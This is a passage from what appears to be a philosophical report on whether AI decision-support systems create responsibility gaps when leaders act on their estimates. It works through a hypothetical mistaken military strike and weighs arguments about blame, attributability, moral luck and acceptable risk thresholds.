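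Sparrow's case against blaming the commander also fails here, by his own standards. The prime minister approved the target herself, so the comparison with artillery holds, and she accepted the risk that the strike would be a mistake. Sparrow agrees that requiring human approval avoids his problem in the short to medium term. He doubts that the requirement will last, because combat keeps getting faster and radio links between weapons and their operators are easy to attack. Those pressures are much stronger in an air battle than in a cabinet room, though a leader with only minutes to respond to a missile warning may be closer to a pilot's position.

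Sparrow thinks a version of the problem returns even where people keep the final decision. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer combines radar and other data into moving icons, which indicate whether an aircraft is friendly and how great a threat it poses. The pilot has no time to check the data behind the icons. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is responsible if an icon is wrong and he shoots down a friendly aircraft, but leaves the question open. In a note, he extends the worry to missile defence. He hopes a person will control the launch of any counterstrike, but points out that this person would still depend on information from an AI.

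Schmidt, Baum and colleagues (2022) think a human in the loop can close the gap if she has access to an explanation of the recommendation. Schmidt's *That wasn't me!* applies this to recruiters who use software to screen applicants. If recruiters know why the software rejected someone and still follow its recommendation, they understand the moral significance of what they are doing, and others can hold them to account for it.

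A prime minister who orders a strike because of a number that nobody can explain may be to blame for relying on it. An explanation of the number would strengthen the case for blaming her, but the lack of one cannot fully excuse her. The philosopher Jannik Zeiser similarly says that a person who relied on an opaque system may be unable to justify her decision and still deserve blame for negligence.

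### Whose judgement the decision expresses

Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that advice from software mainly threatens attributability. Someone has approved the decision, but it is unclear whose values it expresses. He thinks most of the debate about advice has wrongly focused on finding someone to blame when the software makes an error. He calls this a problem of accountability, though in this report's terms it is mostly one of culpability.

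His example is Susan, a recruiter who must choose one person from a large pile of applications. If she read them all, her choice would reflect what she cares about. She wants a diverse staff, sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and is wary of workaholics. But she is short of time, so she uses software that ranks the candidates. She doesn't know how it weighs experience against education or how it treats a commitment to diversity. If she hires the top-ranked candidate, the choice is less hers than if she had read the applications herself, even if the software has every fact right and the candidate is excellent.

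Zeiser says that an attributability gap occurs when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence the decision and the person using it has not endorsed those values as her own. *The decision no one authored*, an essay with a similar recruiter, raises much the same worry but uses the vocabulary differently. It calls the recruiter attributable because her firm can name her, and says the loss is in the content of her responsibility.

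The action threshold hidden behind a ranked list fits Zeiser's definition closely. Suppose the supplier's default setting treats a mistaken strike as four times as bad as a missed attack, so an estimate of 82% is just enough to put a strike at the top. The prime minister would have said ten times as bad if anyone had asked her. That would have raised the threshold to about 91%, and the system would have put waiting at the top on the same evidence. She never hears about the setting and approves the first option. The strike then reflects the supplier's view of how to trade one mistake against the other, or possibly no one's view, since a programmer could have typed in a four as a placeholder and forgotten about it.

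Now suppose that the prime minister would also have said four. Zeiser thinks this lucky agreement does not make the decision hers, because she would also need some insight into the values behind the recommendation. Although she gets the decision she would have wanted, her values played no part in producing it, and she would have approved the top option just as readily if the setting had been two.

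If her officials show her the setting and she accepts it after some thought, the strike is attributable to her. Zeiser allows for cases in between, since attributability can come in degrees.

One objection is that leaders have always relied on other people's values in this way. A general who recommends a strike also has a view about which mistake is worse, and rarely states it as a ratio. Zeiser grants that some outsourcing of value judgements is unavoidable, but he thinks machine learning makes it worse because developers make these judgements at many stages, often by intuition and without recording them. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. The prime minister probably knows whether her general is hawkish, but a software threshold can be written down as a number, and the agency could print it next to the 82%. If she doesn't know the threshold, at least, that is mainly because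 nobody has chosen to show it to her.

### Advice that only describes

The agency might try to solve the problem by deleting the list of options and reporting only the 82%. Zeiser calls systems that recommend an action prescriptive, and systems that only provide information descriptive. If software classifies a mole as possibly cancerous, for example, the doctor still has to decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone.

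He agrees that descriptive systems avoid the most obvious difficulties. A prime minister who sees only the 82% estimate has to set the threshold for a strike herself. If she orders the strike to minimise expected loss, she is implicitly treating a mistaken strike as less than about 4.6 times as bad as a missed attack (0.82 divided by 0.18).

But Zeiser argues that values also enter into descriptions. Philosophers of science have long pointed out that whether evidence is strong enough to accept a claim depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, somebody had to decide how many launchers must leave their base before the indicator fires. If the number is two, the system will miss few attacks but raise many false alarms; if it is twenty, the system will raise few false alarms but miss many attacks. Developers who fear a surprise attack above all will choose a low number, and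 the prime minister will see only that the indicator has fired.

But not every choice behind a number is a value judgement. In the earlier example, changing the base rate alone raised the chance of attack after a single alert from 4.5% to 71%. An analyst who picks the higher base rate because she dreads missing an attack has put her values into the result. If she picks it because those are the only records she could find, she may mislead the prime minister just as badly, but out of ignorance of the facts. Zeiser's own evidence is similarly ambiguous. He cites research on commercial software that guesses people's gender from their faces, which was wrong most often about darker-skinned women. He attributes the errors largely to unrepresentative training data, and to carelessness more than to deliberate value judgements.

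He answers that carefulness is part of a person's character. How sure someone wants to be before she acts and how thoroughly she looks for evidence reveal a good deal about her, and she hands over some of both when she relies on a machine. That seems right, but it is also true of anyone who relies on a laboratory or a newspaper. Descriptive advice therefore leaves an attributability gap, but a smaller one, and the gap is largest where developers had to choose which kind of error to prefer.

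### Which gaps remain

The argument for a culpability gap is weakest when a system only advises. In the border case, several people may be at fault, since one official left a notice unread for four days and nobody in the crisis cell telephoned the foreign ministry. There could still be a gap if the neighbour had faked preparations for an attack as a bluff and everyone on the other side had been fooled despite taking reasonable care. But a bluff could fool human analysts too, so AI would not be the main reason no one was to blame. AI adds more to the difficulty of assigning blame when many people each make a small mistake in building and using the system, which is a version of the problem of many hands.

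About half of the moral accountability gap remains. The prime minister can explain why she thought an 82% chance of attack justified a strike, but neither she nor her advisers can explain why the estimate was 82%. The public accountability gap is harder to close, and of the four it seems the most plausible for advice about war. Parliament has someone to question, but even when a human approves the strike, much of the information Parliament needs is held by an intelligence agency that can cite national security and a company that can cite commercial secrecy.

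Human approval may even widen the active responsibility gap. Developers can assume that the approver will catch any errors, while the approver assumes that the developers already have. But this gap also makes it easier to find someone to blame. If nobody had the job of checking warnings against notices of exercises, somebody failed to assign it, and investigators can ask who.

Zeiser's attributability gap is a fifth gap, and it is most plausible for ranked lists with a hidden threshold. It does not excuse the prime minister. If she let a default setting decide how much risk of a needless war to accept, we may learn little from the strike about how she weighs lives, but she can still be to blame for not weighing them.

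## The case that there is no gap, or that some gaps are acceptable

Many philosophers reject Matthias and Sparrow's conclusion. Some think that there is always a person who chose to take the risk and can answer for it, or that nobody needs to be responsible for a genuine accident. Others accept that responsibility gaps exist but see little harm in them, or even some benefit. Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* surveys these positions and those of people who worry about the gaps. Most of the replies, like the argument they answer, concern machines that act on their own, so they may work better or worse for the border case.

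### Tracing the harm to whoever started the system

The simplest argument against a responsibility gap is that whoever chose to use the system is responsible for the harm. The system may be unpredictable, but that person knew this and used it anyway.

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, defends this view with a thought experiment about a fully automated car factory, where a person presses a start button and robots do the rest. In one version the robots build the car as designed, and in another a part is missing, so they make a replacement that nobody planned. Calderonio accepts that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible for the second car. But he denies that the robots decided anything, because they only ran a program that allowed them to adapt, and they would have done nothing if nobody had pressed the button.

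Calderonio applies this to Sparrow's commander. The commander could choose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that an autonomous weapon might make mistakes, so he had enough knowledge and some control, and others can blame him. Calderonio doesn't think Sparrow's comparison with parents helps the commander, because software never comes to act without anyone's input, as children do when they grow up.

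Several human choices contributed to the harm in the border case. The defence ministry bought the system, the intelligence agency switched it on, the head of intelligence brought its output to the meeting, and the prime minister gave the order. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* notes that any view that holds humans responsible for what AI does leaves open which humans are responsible and whether they had enough control. Calderonio looks for the last human choice that contributed to the harm, which here is the prime minister's. However, the ministry's choice to buy the system also carried a foreseeable risk, and someone else's later choice does not cancel it.

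The best reply is that responsibility for taking a risk may be much less than responsibility for a catastrophe. Suppose the agency's analysts used to raise three false alarms a decade about an imminent attack. The defence minister replaces them with software that raises one and misses no more real attacks than they did. That one false alarm leads to the war. Tracing leads back to the minister, but she made a needless war less likely. She should explain the purchase to parliament, but it would be absurd to blame her for 140 deaths. If she had ignored a report that the software would raise nine false alarms a decade, she would be to blame, but only for tripling the risk of a needless war.

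Tracing therefore shows whose decision to examine, but not whether the risk was worth taking or how much of the blame for the outcome should fall on the person who took it. Calderonio himself claims only to narrow the gap.

### Control over a risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich made a more careful argument in 2019, starting from a definition of control. A person controls an outcome if there is an order she could give such that:

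- if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous aircraft to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular column of trucks. If the day had gone slightly differently, it might have bombed something else or nothing. By this definition, the commander did not control whether the aircraft bombed that column, but he did control whether there was an aircraft over the region that might bomb something. Himmelreich calls the bombing of the column a particular outcome and the possibility of a bombing a probabilistic outcome. He argues that control over the probabilistic outcome is enough to satisfy the control condition, so the commander must answer for having taken the risk.

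He compares this to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. In another of Himmelreich's examples, which involves no malice, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and a ranger both die. She has to explain why she took the risk, but whether she deserves blame depends on her evidence and on whether she was reckless.

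The argument's drawback is that it makes the commander responsible for a risk and not, strictly speaking, for the bombing. Himmelreich accepts this. He points out that three claims cannot all be true: that the commander did not control the particular bombing, that responsibility requires control, and that the commander is responsible for the particular bombing. He rejects the third. Someone who uses Fischer and Ravizza's weaker idea of control can reject the first instead. Others reject the second, for example because they think people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgements. Philosophers are unlikely to settle this soon. Oimann and Tollon (2024) observe that the field has developed new divisions without becoming much clearer about what a responsible agent is.

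In the border case, the prime minister clearly controlled whether the strike took place, but it is less clear that she controlled whether there was a war. If the neighbour really had been about to attack, holding fire would also have led to war, and situations like that are surely similar enough to count. Holding fire does not guarantee peace in the way that keeping an aircraft on the ground guarantees that it will bomb nobody. By Himmelreich's definition, then, she may not have controlled whether there was a war, or even whether there was a risk of one. She did control whether her own state started a war that might be needless, which is what the families would ask her about, and that is enough to make her answerable.

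Himmelreich leaves open how unlikely an outcome can be and still belong to the risk a person controls, which matters a great deal for escalation. Suppose the strike had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a nuclear war that would kill ten million people. The expected number of deaths from such a war is 1,000, about seven times the number the strike killed. A leader who dismissed that war as too unlikely to consider would have ignored most of the danger.

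### Demanding answers

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that AI creates a responsibility gap. Danaher summarises the argument as a dilemma in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If investigators can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then it was a mistake to demand that someone be responsible, and there is still no gap.

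The second half of the dilemma is unconvincing, because the families' demand for someone to answer for what happened may be reasonable even if nobody can meet it. Similarly, when a village's only doctor dies, its sick people still need treatment even though they have nobody to ask for it.

Tigard is more persuasive about why people hold one another responsible. In a passage that *Find the Gap* quotes, he says that people often blame and punish others because they want them to learn from their mistakes, not necessarily because they think they deserve to suffer. *Find the Gap* directs blame and punishment at the humans who design and use AI systems, since they can understand moral reasons and do better next time. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* similarly says that a person hurt by a friend's carelessness shows she is upset partly to get an apology and a change in behaviour.

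This approach does not depend on finding someone to blame. The families could ask the intelligence agency why nobody compared the warning with the notice of the exercise. The agency could admit the failure and make someone responsible for such comparisons, whether or not anyone deserved to be fired.

But people learn best from mistakes that are frequent and small. A hospital that misreads a scan can do better with the next patient, while a government may learn only after a needless war, and a nuclear war may leave nobody to learn from it. Existing practices can handle advice on escalation only if they start with false alarms that nobody acted on. An agency would have to explain why its system put the probability of an attack at 82% when none was coming. Governments have much less reason to demand such explanations when no one has died, and the public may never hear about the alarm.

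### Gaps without wrongdoing

In 2022, the philosopher Peter Königs conceded more to Matthias. He granted that responsibility gaps may arise but saw little reason to worry about them. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, quotes him at length to disagree with him.

Königs holds that a gap can plausibly arise only when the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. An engineer who was negligent is to blame, however autonomous the machine was. This is also a reply to the worry that gaps will make people less careful, since anyone who is careless is still to blame.

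Champagne thinks it is contradictory to accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a problem, just as it would be to say that a calamity occurred but bothered no one. If Matthias had called the gap "the responsibility problem", Königs could not have taken this position. This argument shows little more than that the word "gap" suggests something bad. Königs could say instead that machines sometimes cause harm for which no one is responsible, and that this is no worse than when lightning kills a hiker. Champagne would then need to explain why the two cases differ.

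Champagne argues that machines weaken the evidence of wrongdoing. People usually suspect a manufacturer of negligence because its product has failed. If a robot makes its own choices, a terrible act is no evidence of how much care its makers took, so careless makers can escape blame. But Champagne has in mind a robot with something like free will, which he says nobody has built. The errors of the system in the border case come instead from training data, a base rate and a set of thresholds that people chose.

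Even so, investigators may struggle to detect carelessness in those choices, since analysts can defend very different base rates. If investigators cannot tell a careful choice from a convenient one, fear of blame will not make analysts more careful. Königs's answer about incentives therefore works only if agencies record who made each choice and why. Investigators can then assess the reasons and blame an analyst who recorded none.

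His argument also concerns blame alone, and it leaves any duty to explain or compensate untouched.

### Acceptable risk

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, conclude that there are no responsibility gaps. They agree that some harms are blameless, but say that in other cases the blame is indirect and falls on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. In their view, people should build autonomous machines so that the risk they pose is morally acceptable, and a machine that falls short of this has a control gap rather than a responsibility gap. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons, and they argue from just war theory, the tradition that Sparrow relied on.

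It makes sense to shift attention from blame after a disaster to risk before it, but this approach faces two difficulties when applied to advice on war.

The risk of a mistaken recommendation to strike is as hard to check as the system's calibration. Suppose a parliament will tolerate at most one mistaken strike recommendation per century. To be 95% confident that a system meets this standard, the agency would have to run it for about 300 years without a mistake.

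An advisory system has no fixed level of risk, because the risk depends on how often leaders follow its advice. Suppose that it wrongly recommends a strike once every ten years. If leaders reject nine in ten of these recommendations, there will be one mistaken strike per century, compared with one every 20 years if they reject only half. The same software could therefore be acceptable for one government and far too dangerous for another. Any standard would have to cover the people who receive the advice, and they would also have to be included among those to blame.

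*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The border case involves problems with both knowledge and control, because nobody could explain the 82% and a supplier controlled a threshold that an elected government should have set.

### Punishment and tragic choices

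People who have suffered a terrible harm often want someone to punish. In 2016, Danaher described a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but no one deserves it. Showing that everyone took reasonable care does not close this gap, and may make it worse, because it leaves 140 families with nobody to be angry at. They may turn on a scapegoat, such as a junior analyst who entered a number that her superiors had approved. In a conflict between states, they may also want revenge on the whole of the other country. A government that could put a culprit on trial might be able to offer its neighbour more than an apology, though in the border case the neighbour retaliated before any inquiry could begin.

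By 2022, Danaher had come to think that some gaps are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet. For example, a doctor with two dying patients, one aged 80 and the other 50, might have the time and equipment to save only one. Whichever she saves, she may reasonably feel that she has failed the other.

Danaher describes several ways of coping with such choices. People can pretend there is no conflict, or they can make the decision and live with the guilt. They can also hand the choice to someone else, but then that person suffers instead. Facebook's content moderators, for instance, look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. A machine does not suffer, so handing it the choice could spare everyone. This works only if people do not blame whoever handed the choice over, which is why Danaher thinks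 they should sometimes leave the gap open.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci disagrees, arguing that hospital managers who let a machine divide up their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be right even if the resulting choice is open to criticism. Two farmers fighting over a field can sensibly take the dispute to an arbitrator, and doing so doesn't make the ruling theirs. Danaher defends delegation only when the choice is really tragic and people are confident that the system is reliable and takes the moral conflict into account.

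### Whether war is a tragic choice of this kind

Some wartime choices fit Danaher's argument fairly well. Suppose a country under bombardment has enough interceptors to protect only one of two cities. People will die either way, and the officer who chooses may never get over it. If parliament has openly approved a rule for making this choice in advance, letting a machine apply it could spare her from having to choose without making anyone else worse off. But this is a defensive choice that doesn't escalate the conflict.

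In the border case, no attack was coming, and a telephone call would have shown this. The prime minister was therefore mistaken in thinking she faced a tragic choice between her own citizens and the neighbour's soldiers. The doctor's conflict, by contrast, would remain even if she knew everything about her patients. In a crisis, whether there is a conflict often depends on a factual question that someone could investigate further, and a leader who feels relieved of the choice has less reason to investigate.

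Even when an attack really is coming, the comparison with the arbitrator fails, because both farmers agreed to accept her ruling, while the neighbour's soldiers never agreed to let the prime minister's software determine whether they are killed.

The doctor's distress also does no good, since one of her patients will die whatever she feels. But a leader's dread of killing people by mistake may make her wait, and in the border case waiting would have prevented the war. Although dread can also paralyse a leader who needs to act, governments should not want to remove it from decisions to start wars.

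Finally, advice does not relieve the prime minister of the choice, because she still has to approve the strike. She can feel relieved only by telling herself that the machine decided. That is closer to pretending there is no conflict, which Danaher considers the least morally attractive way of coping. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers this kind of self-deception the most pressing ethical risk of military AI, and fears that commanders will use the systems as an excuse to give up their responsibility for judgement. Competition with China adds to the temptation, because it makes hesitation look weak.

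Danaher's later argument therefore fails for the resort to force, at least when leaders could still find out more or hold back.

### Which denials succeed for advice

Tracing and Himmelreich's argument are the strongest of these. They show that someone must answer for the strike if the prime minister was free to refuse, had time to ask questions and knew that the estimate might be wrong. These assumptions hold in the border case. They would not hold if she had had four minutes and a screen that read "attack confirmed". Investigators would then have to examine more closely whoever designed the screen and the procedure.

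Königs is right that no one ought to be blamed for a war in which no one did wrong, but his argument depends on investigators being able to recognise wrongdoing. Tigard's argument depends on there being people who can be made to answer, including the contractor's statisticians. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's depends on a measure of risk that nobody yet has for advice about war. None of these arguments closes the attributability gap that Zeiser describes, because a leader can be fully answerable for a strike that expresses a supplier's values.

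They also do not settle how much the prime minister is to blame. If she is responsible for taking a risk, she will argue that an 82% chance of attack made it worth taking.

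## Whether acting on a probability excuses the person who acted

In the border case, people made avoidable mistakes, so the prime minister can hardly blame the war on bad luck. Suppose instead that the system is well calibrated, though nobody could establish this for a real one, and that its estimate of the chance of an attack is 90%. Officials look for notices of an exercise and find none, because the neighbour never sent one. The prime minister telephones the neighbour's leader, who refuses the call. The prime minister regards a mistaken strike as five times as bad as a missed attack, so 90% is above her threshold, and she orders the strike. It kills 140 people, and the launchers turn out to have been on an exercise.

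The false alarm doesn't show that the 90% estimate was wrong, because about one in ten of a well-calibrated system's 90% warnings will be false. The prime minister has a strong claim that she is not to blame for acting on it. It is less clear whether she did nothing wrong, or did something wrong and has an excuse.

### Wrong by the facts and wrong by the evidence

An act is justified if it was permissible, and excused if it was wrong but the person who did it is not to blame. A driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital is justified, while a driver who speeds because the accelerator jams is excused.

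The prime minister's claim is hard to classify because an act can be wrong by one standard and right by another. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, distinguishes acts that are wrong given all the facts, given the person's evidence, and given the person's beliefs. The strike was wrong given the facts, since the soldiers at the launchers weren't threatening anyone. If one of them had shot down an approaching aircraft, he would have been defending himself against an unjust attack. But the strike may well have been right given the prime minister's evidence and beliefs. She therefore has a justification if we judge by the evidence, but only an excuse if we judge by the facts.

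Unlike many philosophers, Lazar thinks that the risk a person takes also affects how badly she wrongs the victim. In his main example, a demolition worker called Allie blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, there was a 1% chance that anyone was in the building. In another, she had heard a voice that might have come from a television, and the chance was 80%. Bruce dies in both versions, but Lazar argues that Allie wrongs him more seriously in the second. By going ahead at 80%, she shows that she values avoiding an innocent person's death at no more than 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. At 1%, she could value it at up to 100 times the profit. The higher risk also makes Bruce's survival depend more on luck.

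Another version is closer to a first strike. The radio reports that a sniper in the building is shooting people at a rally, and through a telescope Allie sees a man who seems to be aiming a rifle. She is 99% sure that he is the sniper and blows up the building. The man is Bruce, who is holding a camera with a long lens. Lazar holds that Allie still violates Bruce's right to life, though less seriously than if she had been only 20% sure.

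On this view the prime minister wronged the 140 soldiers and technicians, but less seriously than if she had struck at 60%. A leader who strikes at 60% to minimise expected loss must think a mistaken strike less than 1.5 times as bad as a missed attack, whereas at 90% she can think it almost nine times as bad. This seems to describe the families' possible complaint fairly. They need not show that she was careless, because their relatives had a right not to be attacked and kept it despite the high probability.

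Lazar's account measures risk by what the person sincerely believed, which has an awkward consequence for machine advice. If Allie hears a human cry in central London and sincerely takes it for a bushbaby, her act shows no more disrespect for Bruce than her mistaken belief implies. So a leader who believes whatever number is on the screen would wrong her victims less than a sceptical leader who acted on the same number. Lazar could reply that the leader who believed the number may still be to blame, since he distinguishes wrongness from blame. If someone had drugged Allie to make her reckless, she would wrong Bruce just as much but probably be blameless. For a public official, though, it seems better to ask what probability she should have believed.

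### Moral luck

The prime minister had no control over whether this was the one case in ten. If another prime minister acted with the same care on the same estimate and the attack was real, her country would probably celebrate her. In the 1970s, the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this general problem moral luck. It arises when people praise or blame someone for something that depended partly on factors outside that person's control.

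In the usual example, two drivers run a red light. One crosses an empty road, and the other kills a child. Most people blame the second driver more, although both did the same thing. If blame requires control, the drivers deserve equal blame, and neither prime minister deserves any, since both were careful. Bad luck may increase the blame for a fault, but it is much harder to believe that it can make someone blameworthy who was not at fault.

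Luck matters more in the original border case, where nobody telephoned the foreign ministry. If an attack had been coming, the same people would have made the same mistake, but there would have been no inquiry. Inquiries usually follow disasters, and investigators who know the outcome may judge the decision too harshly. In experiments by Raphael Max and Matthias Uhl, people judged the same investment to be less moral when it lost money, and relabelled it as speculation or gambling. To judge its leaders' decisions fairly, a government would also examine the strikes that turned out well.

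The unlucky prime minister may have reason to feel and act differently from the lucky one, even if they are equally to blame. Williams thought that a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own should feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not. Susan Wolf similarly says that outsiders should blame equally careless people equally, but that the unlucky one should accept a special connection to what she caused. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* argues that when judges and doctors make decisions that put people's lives at stake, those people deserve a human decision-maker who appreciates what the decision means for them, even if a machine would have decided correctly. If that extends to war, the prime minister owes the families more than a statement that the estimate was 90%, even if she is blameless.

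### One decision and a policy

The prime minister can't plead that she didn't know the alarm might be false, because the estimate gave a one in ten chance that it was. She has to try to justify her decision by arguing that the risk was worth taking.

This is even clearer for whoever set the threshold. If a state acts on ten independent warnings, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If it acts on a thousand, it should expect about 100 mistakes. A 90% threshold would produce somewhat fewer, because some warnings would be well above it. The official who approves the threshold still accepts in advance that there will be mistakes, and knows roughly how many. He therefore cannot say after a strike that he did not expect false warnings, even if the prime minister can truthfully say that she did not expect this one to be false.

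The 65% depends on the errors being independent, but the 100 does not. If all the warnings share a flaw, such as training data from a single army's exercises, the errors may cluster, and most of the needless wars could fall in one bad year without changing the average.

A prime minister is unlikely to face even ten such decisions, but the risk of a mistake accumulates across countries. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states acted once on a warning that was 90% likely to be correct, and the warnings were independent, there would be about a 61% chance of at least one mistake, even though each leader could say that she had probably been right.

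A government that acts repeatedly on probability estimates must also decide what to do after its first mistake. *Anton's Game* (Lazar, 2016) discusses repeated choices that each risk someone's death. One view, which Lazar attributes to Cécile Fabre and Darrel Moellendorf, sets a limit on acceptable harm at the start and forbids further sacrifices once that limit is reached. Lazar finds this too severe. But a mistake should at least change what the government believes about its system. If the system were well calibrated and its errors were independent, two warnings in a row at 90% would both be false only 1% of the time, so a government that kept its threshold for acting after the second false warning would need a good explanation.

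The people who accept the errors may not be the ones who suffer them. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) proposes that institutions distribute responsibility by rules people would choose without knowing whether they would be a politician, a company executive or a young lieutenant. This would stop senior people from designing rules that protect themselves. But all three belong to the state that uses the weapon. A fair choice of threshold would also have to consider what someone would accept if she might be one of the neighbour's technicians.

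### Tolerated error in engineering

Engineers build things that they know will sometimes fail. Simpson and Müller use engineering practice to work out when someone is to blame for a death caused by an autonomous weapon. They say that every engineered system has a tolerance level, which is the degree of reliability it ought to have. Setting that level means balancing the cost of building the system against its value, the harm it does when it fails, and who suffers that harm.

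The argument begins with the example of a bridge. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is at fault, and probably so is the official who inspected it. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-tonne lorry over it despite a five-tonne limit, the driver is at fault. But if the bridge meets a reasonable standard and collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because building a stronger one would have used resources that were better spent elsewhere.

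A single failure doesn't always show whether a product meets its standard. Simpson and Müller give the example of the malaria drug Mefloquine. Suppose the standard allows at most one patient in 1,000 to hallucinate. If a patient hallucinates, a regulator has to look at everyone who took the drug to tell whether it is acceptable. If it is, the company may still owe that patient compensation, although it has done nothing blameworthy. Simpson and Müller call the equivalent for weapons a blameworthiness gap. They think a weapon could cause some civilian deaths of this kind and still be permissible.

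The well-calibrated warning resembles the drug. A 90% estimate implies one false alarm in ten, so a single false alarm does not show that anything is wrong with the system. On this account, if 90% was an acceptable standard for acting, nobody would be to blame for the mistaken strike, though the state could still owe the families compensation.

Simpson and Müller set two limits on the standard governments may choose. The weapon must put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They borrow the reasoning from the philosopher James Lenman, who thinks anyone who imposes a risk must take precautions for each affected person and be able to justify the risk to each of them. In one of his examples, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths.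 Another leaves only 11 by making 19 million people much safer, but it raises the risk for the remaining million to 1 in 100,000. Those million people could reasonably object that the second policy sacrifices them for the others.

A warning system could easily have the same effect. If it reduces missed attacks by recommending more strikes, it makes one country's citizens safer by putting the neighbour's soldiers in more danger. Simpson and Müller's condition is about civilians, whom soldiers may not attack even in war. In peacetime, the neighbour's soldiers have an equally strong claim not to be attacked.

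The risk also depends on how often a government consults the system. Suppose that human analysts issue three strike warnings in a generation, each with a 10% chance of being false. Software halves the error rate, but it is so cheap and quick that the government acts on 20 warnings in the same period. The expected number of mistaken strikes rises from 0.3 to 1, even though each warning is more reliable. Simpson and Müller take seriously the related objection that powerful new weapons may make it too easy to go to war, and they say that a weapon could meet their conditions and still be impermissible.

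### An event that can happen only once

Engineering standards are not ruled out just because a war will happen once or not at all. A particular bridge can also collapse only once, and engineers can still estimate the risk because they have tested steel and concrete many thousands of times and understand the physics. Developers of a warning system have no comparable tests or theory for a government's decision to attack, for the same reasons that they cannot check the system's calibration.

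However well its system is tested, a state that launches nuclear weapons by mistake may not survive to benefit from the cases the system gets right. A drug regulator, by contrast, can accept that a drug will make one patient in 1,000 hallucinate because it protects the other 999. Simpson and Müller allow for standards that require absolute reliability because failure would be too serious. No system is certain to meet such a standard, so anyone who adopts it accepts that somebody will be to blame for every failure, and may reasonably decide not to build the system.

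A nuclear state may reply that missing a real attack would also be a catastrophe, so it cannot guard only against false alarms. This is a serious reply from a state that would lose all its missiles if it waited, but a much weaker one from a state whose submarines could retaliate after an attack, because that state can avoid a mistaken first strike by waiting until it has been attacked. Acting on a warning that gives a 90% probability of attack is therefore harder to justify when a government could have arranged its forces so that it did not need to.

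### How sure a person must be before killing

Many people believe that it is wrong to kill innocent people even to save a larger number of others. This view is deontological, meaning that it limits what people may do to one another, whatever the benefits. Such views provide a good deal of guidance when everyone knows the facts, but often little when there is a 10% chance that the targets are innocent.

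*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) argues that absolute prohibitions work badly when outcomes are uncertain. A prohibition on killing the innocent almost never applies if it requires certainty that the victims are innocent, but it forbids nearly all use of force, and most driving, if it covers any chance of killing an innocent person. A limit between these extremes creates paradoxes. Suppose that a state may accept up to a 20% chance of a wrongful strike, and that each strike independently has a 10% chance of being wrongful. One strike is permissible, and so are two, because the chance that at least one is wrongful is 19%. With three the chance is 27%, so the plan as a whole is forbidden although each strike in it is allowed.

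Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, tries to defend the idea that good consequences can justify small risks of violating a duty but never large ones. But if some benefit outweighs a 1% risk, a big enough benefit should seemingly outweigh a 50% risk. Barrington proposes a rule called Filtered Maximization, which filters out some acts using a separate "duty value" assigned to outcomes.

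Lazar argues in *In dubious battle* (2018) against requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt before killing. He thinks deontologists should use decision theory, the kind of reasoning behind the threshold formula, and include people's rights in the values they assign to outcomes. *Risky Killing* illustrates this with admittedly artificial numbers. Intentionally killing an innocent person counts as −100 if the killer is certain that the victim is innocent, and this shrinks towards −50 as the killer becomes certain that he is not. If there is a 10% chance that the victim is innocent, killing him if he is innocent counts as −55, and the expected value is 0.1 × −55, or −5.5. At 18% it is 0.18 × −59, or about −10.6. With these weights, the expected moral harm of a strike is nearly twice as great when the probability that the target is not innocent is 82% rather than 90%, so the strike needs a correspondingly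 larger benefit to justify it.

This approach avoids the arbitrary line and takes the stakes into account, which seems right for war. It also means that a leader has to defend the weights as well as the probability, and she may not know the weights if a supplier chose them.

### Statistical evidence against a particular party

Courts sometimes refuse to act on a high probability. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson describes two men who both fire at a third, who dies from a single pellet. One of them, Tice, fired 95 of the 100 pellets, so the probability that he fired the fatal one is 95%, but most people feel that a jury should not convict him of murder on that basis. Yet they might accept a conviction based on a witness who is right less than 95% of the time. Ross (2024) discusses this puzzle as the "Proof Paradox".

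Philosophers disagree about what is missing from statistical evidence. Thomson wanted evidence with a causal connection to the crime. Others ask whether the evidence would have been different if the accused were innocent. A good witness's testimony probably would have been, but the pellet count would have been the same whoever fired the fatal shot. Some think nothing is missing, and that courts should go by probabilities and the harm wrong verdicts would do.

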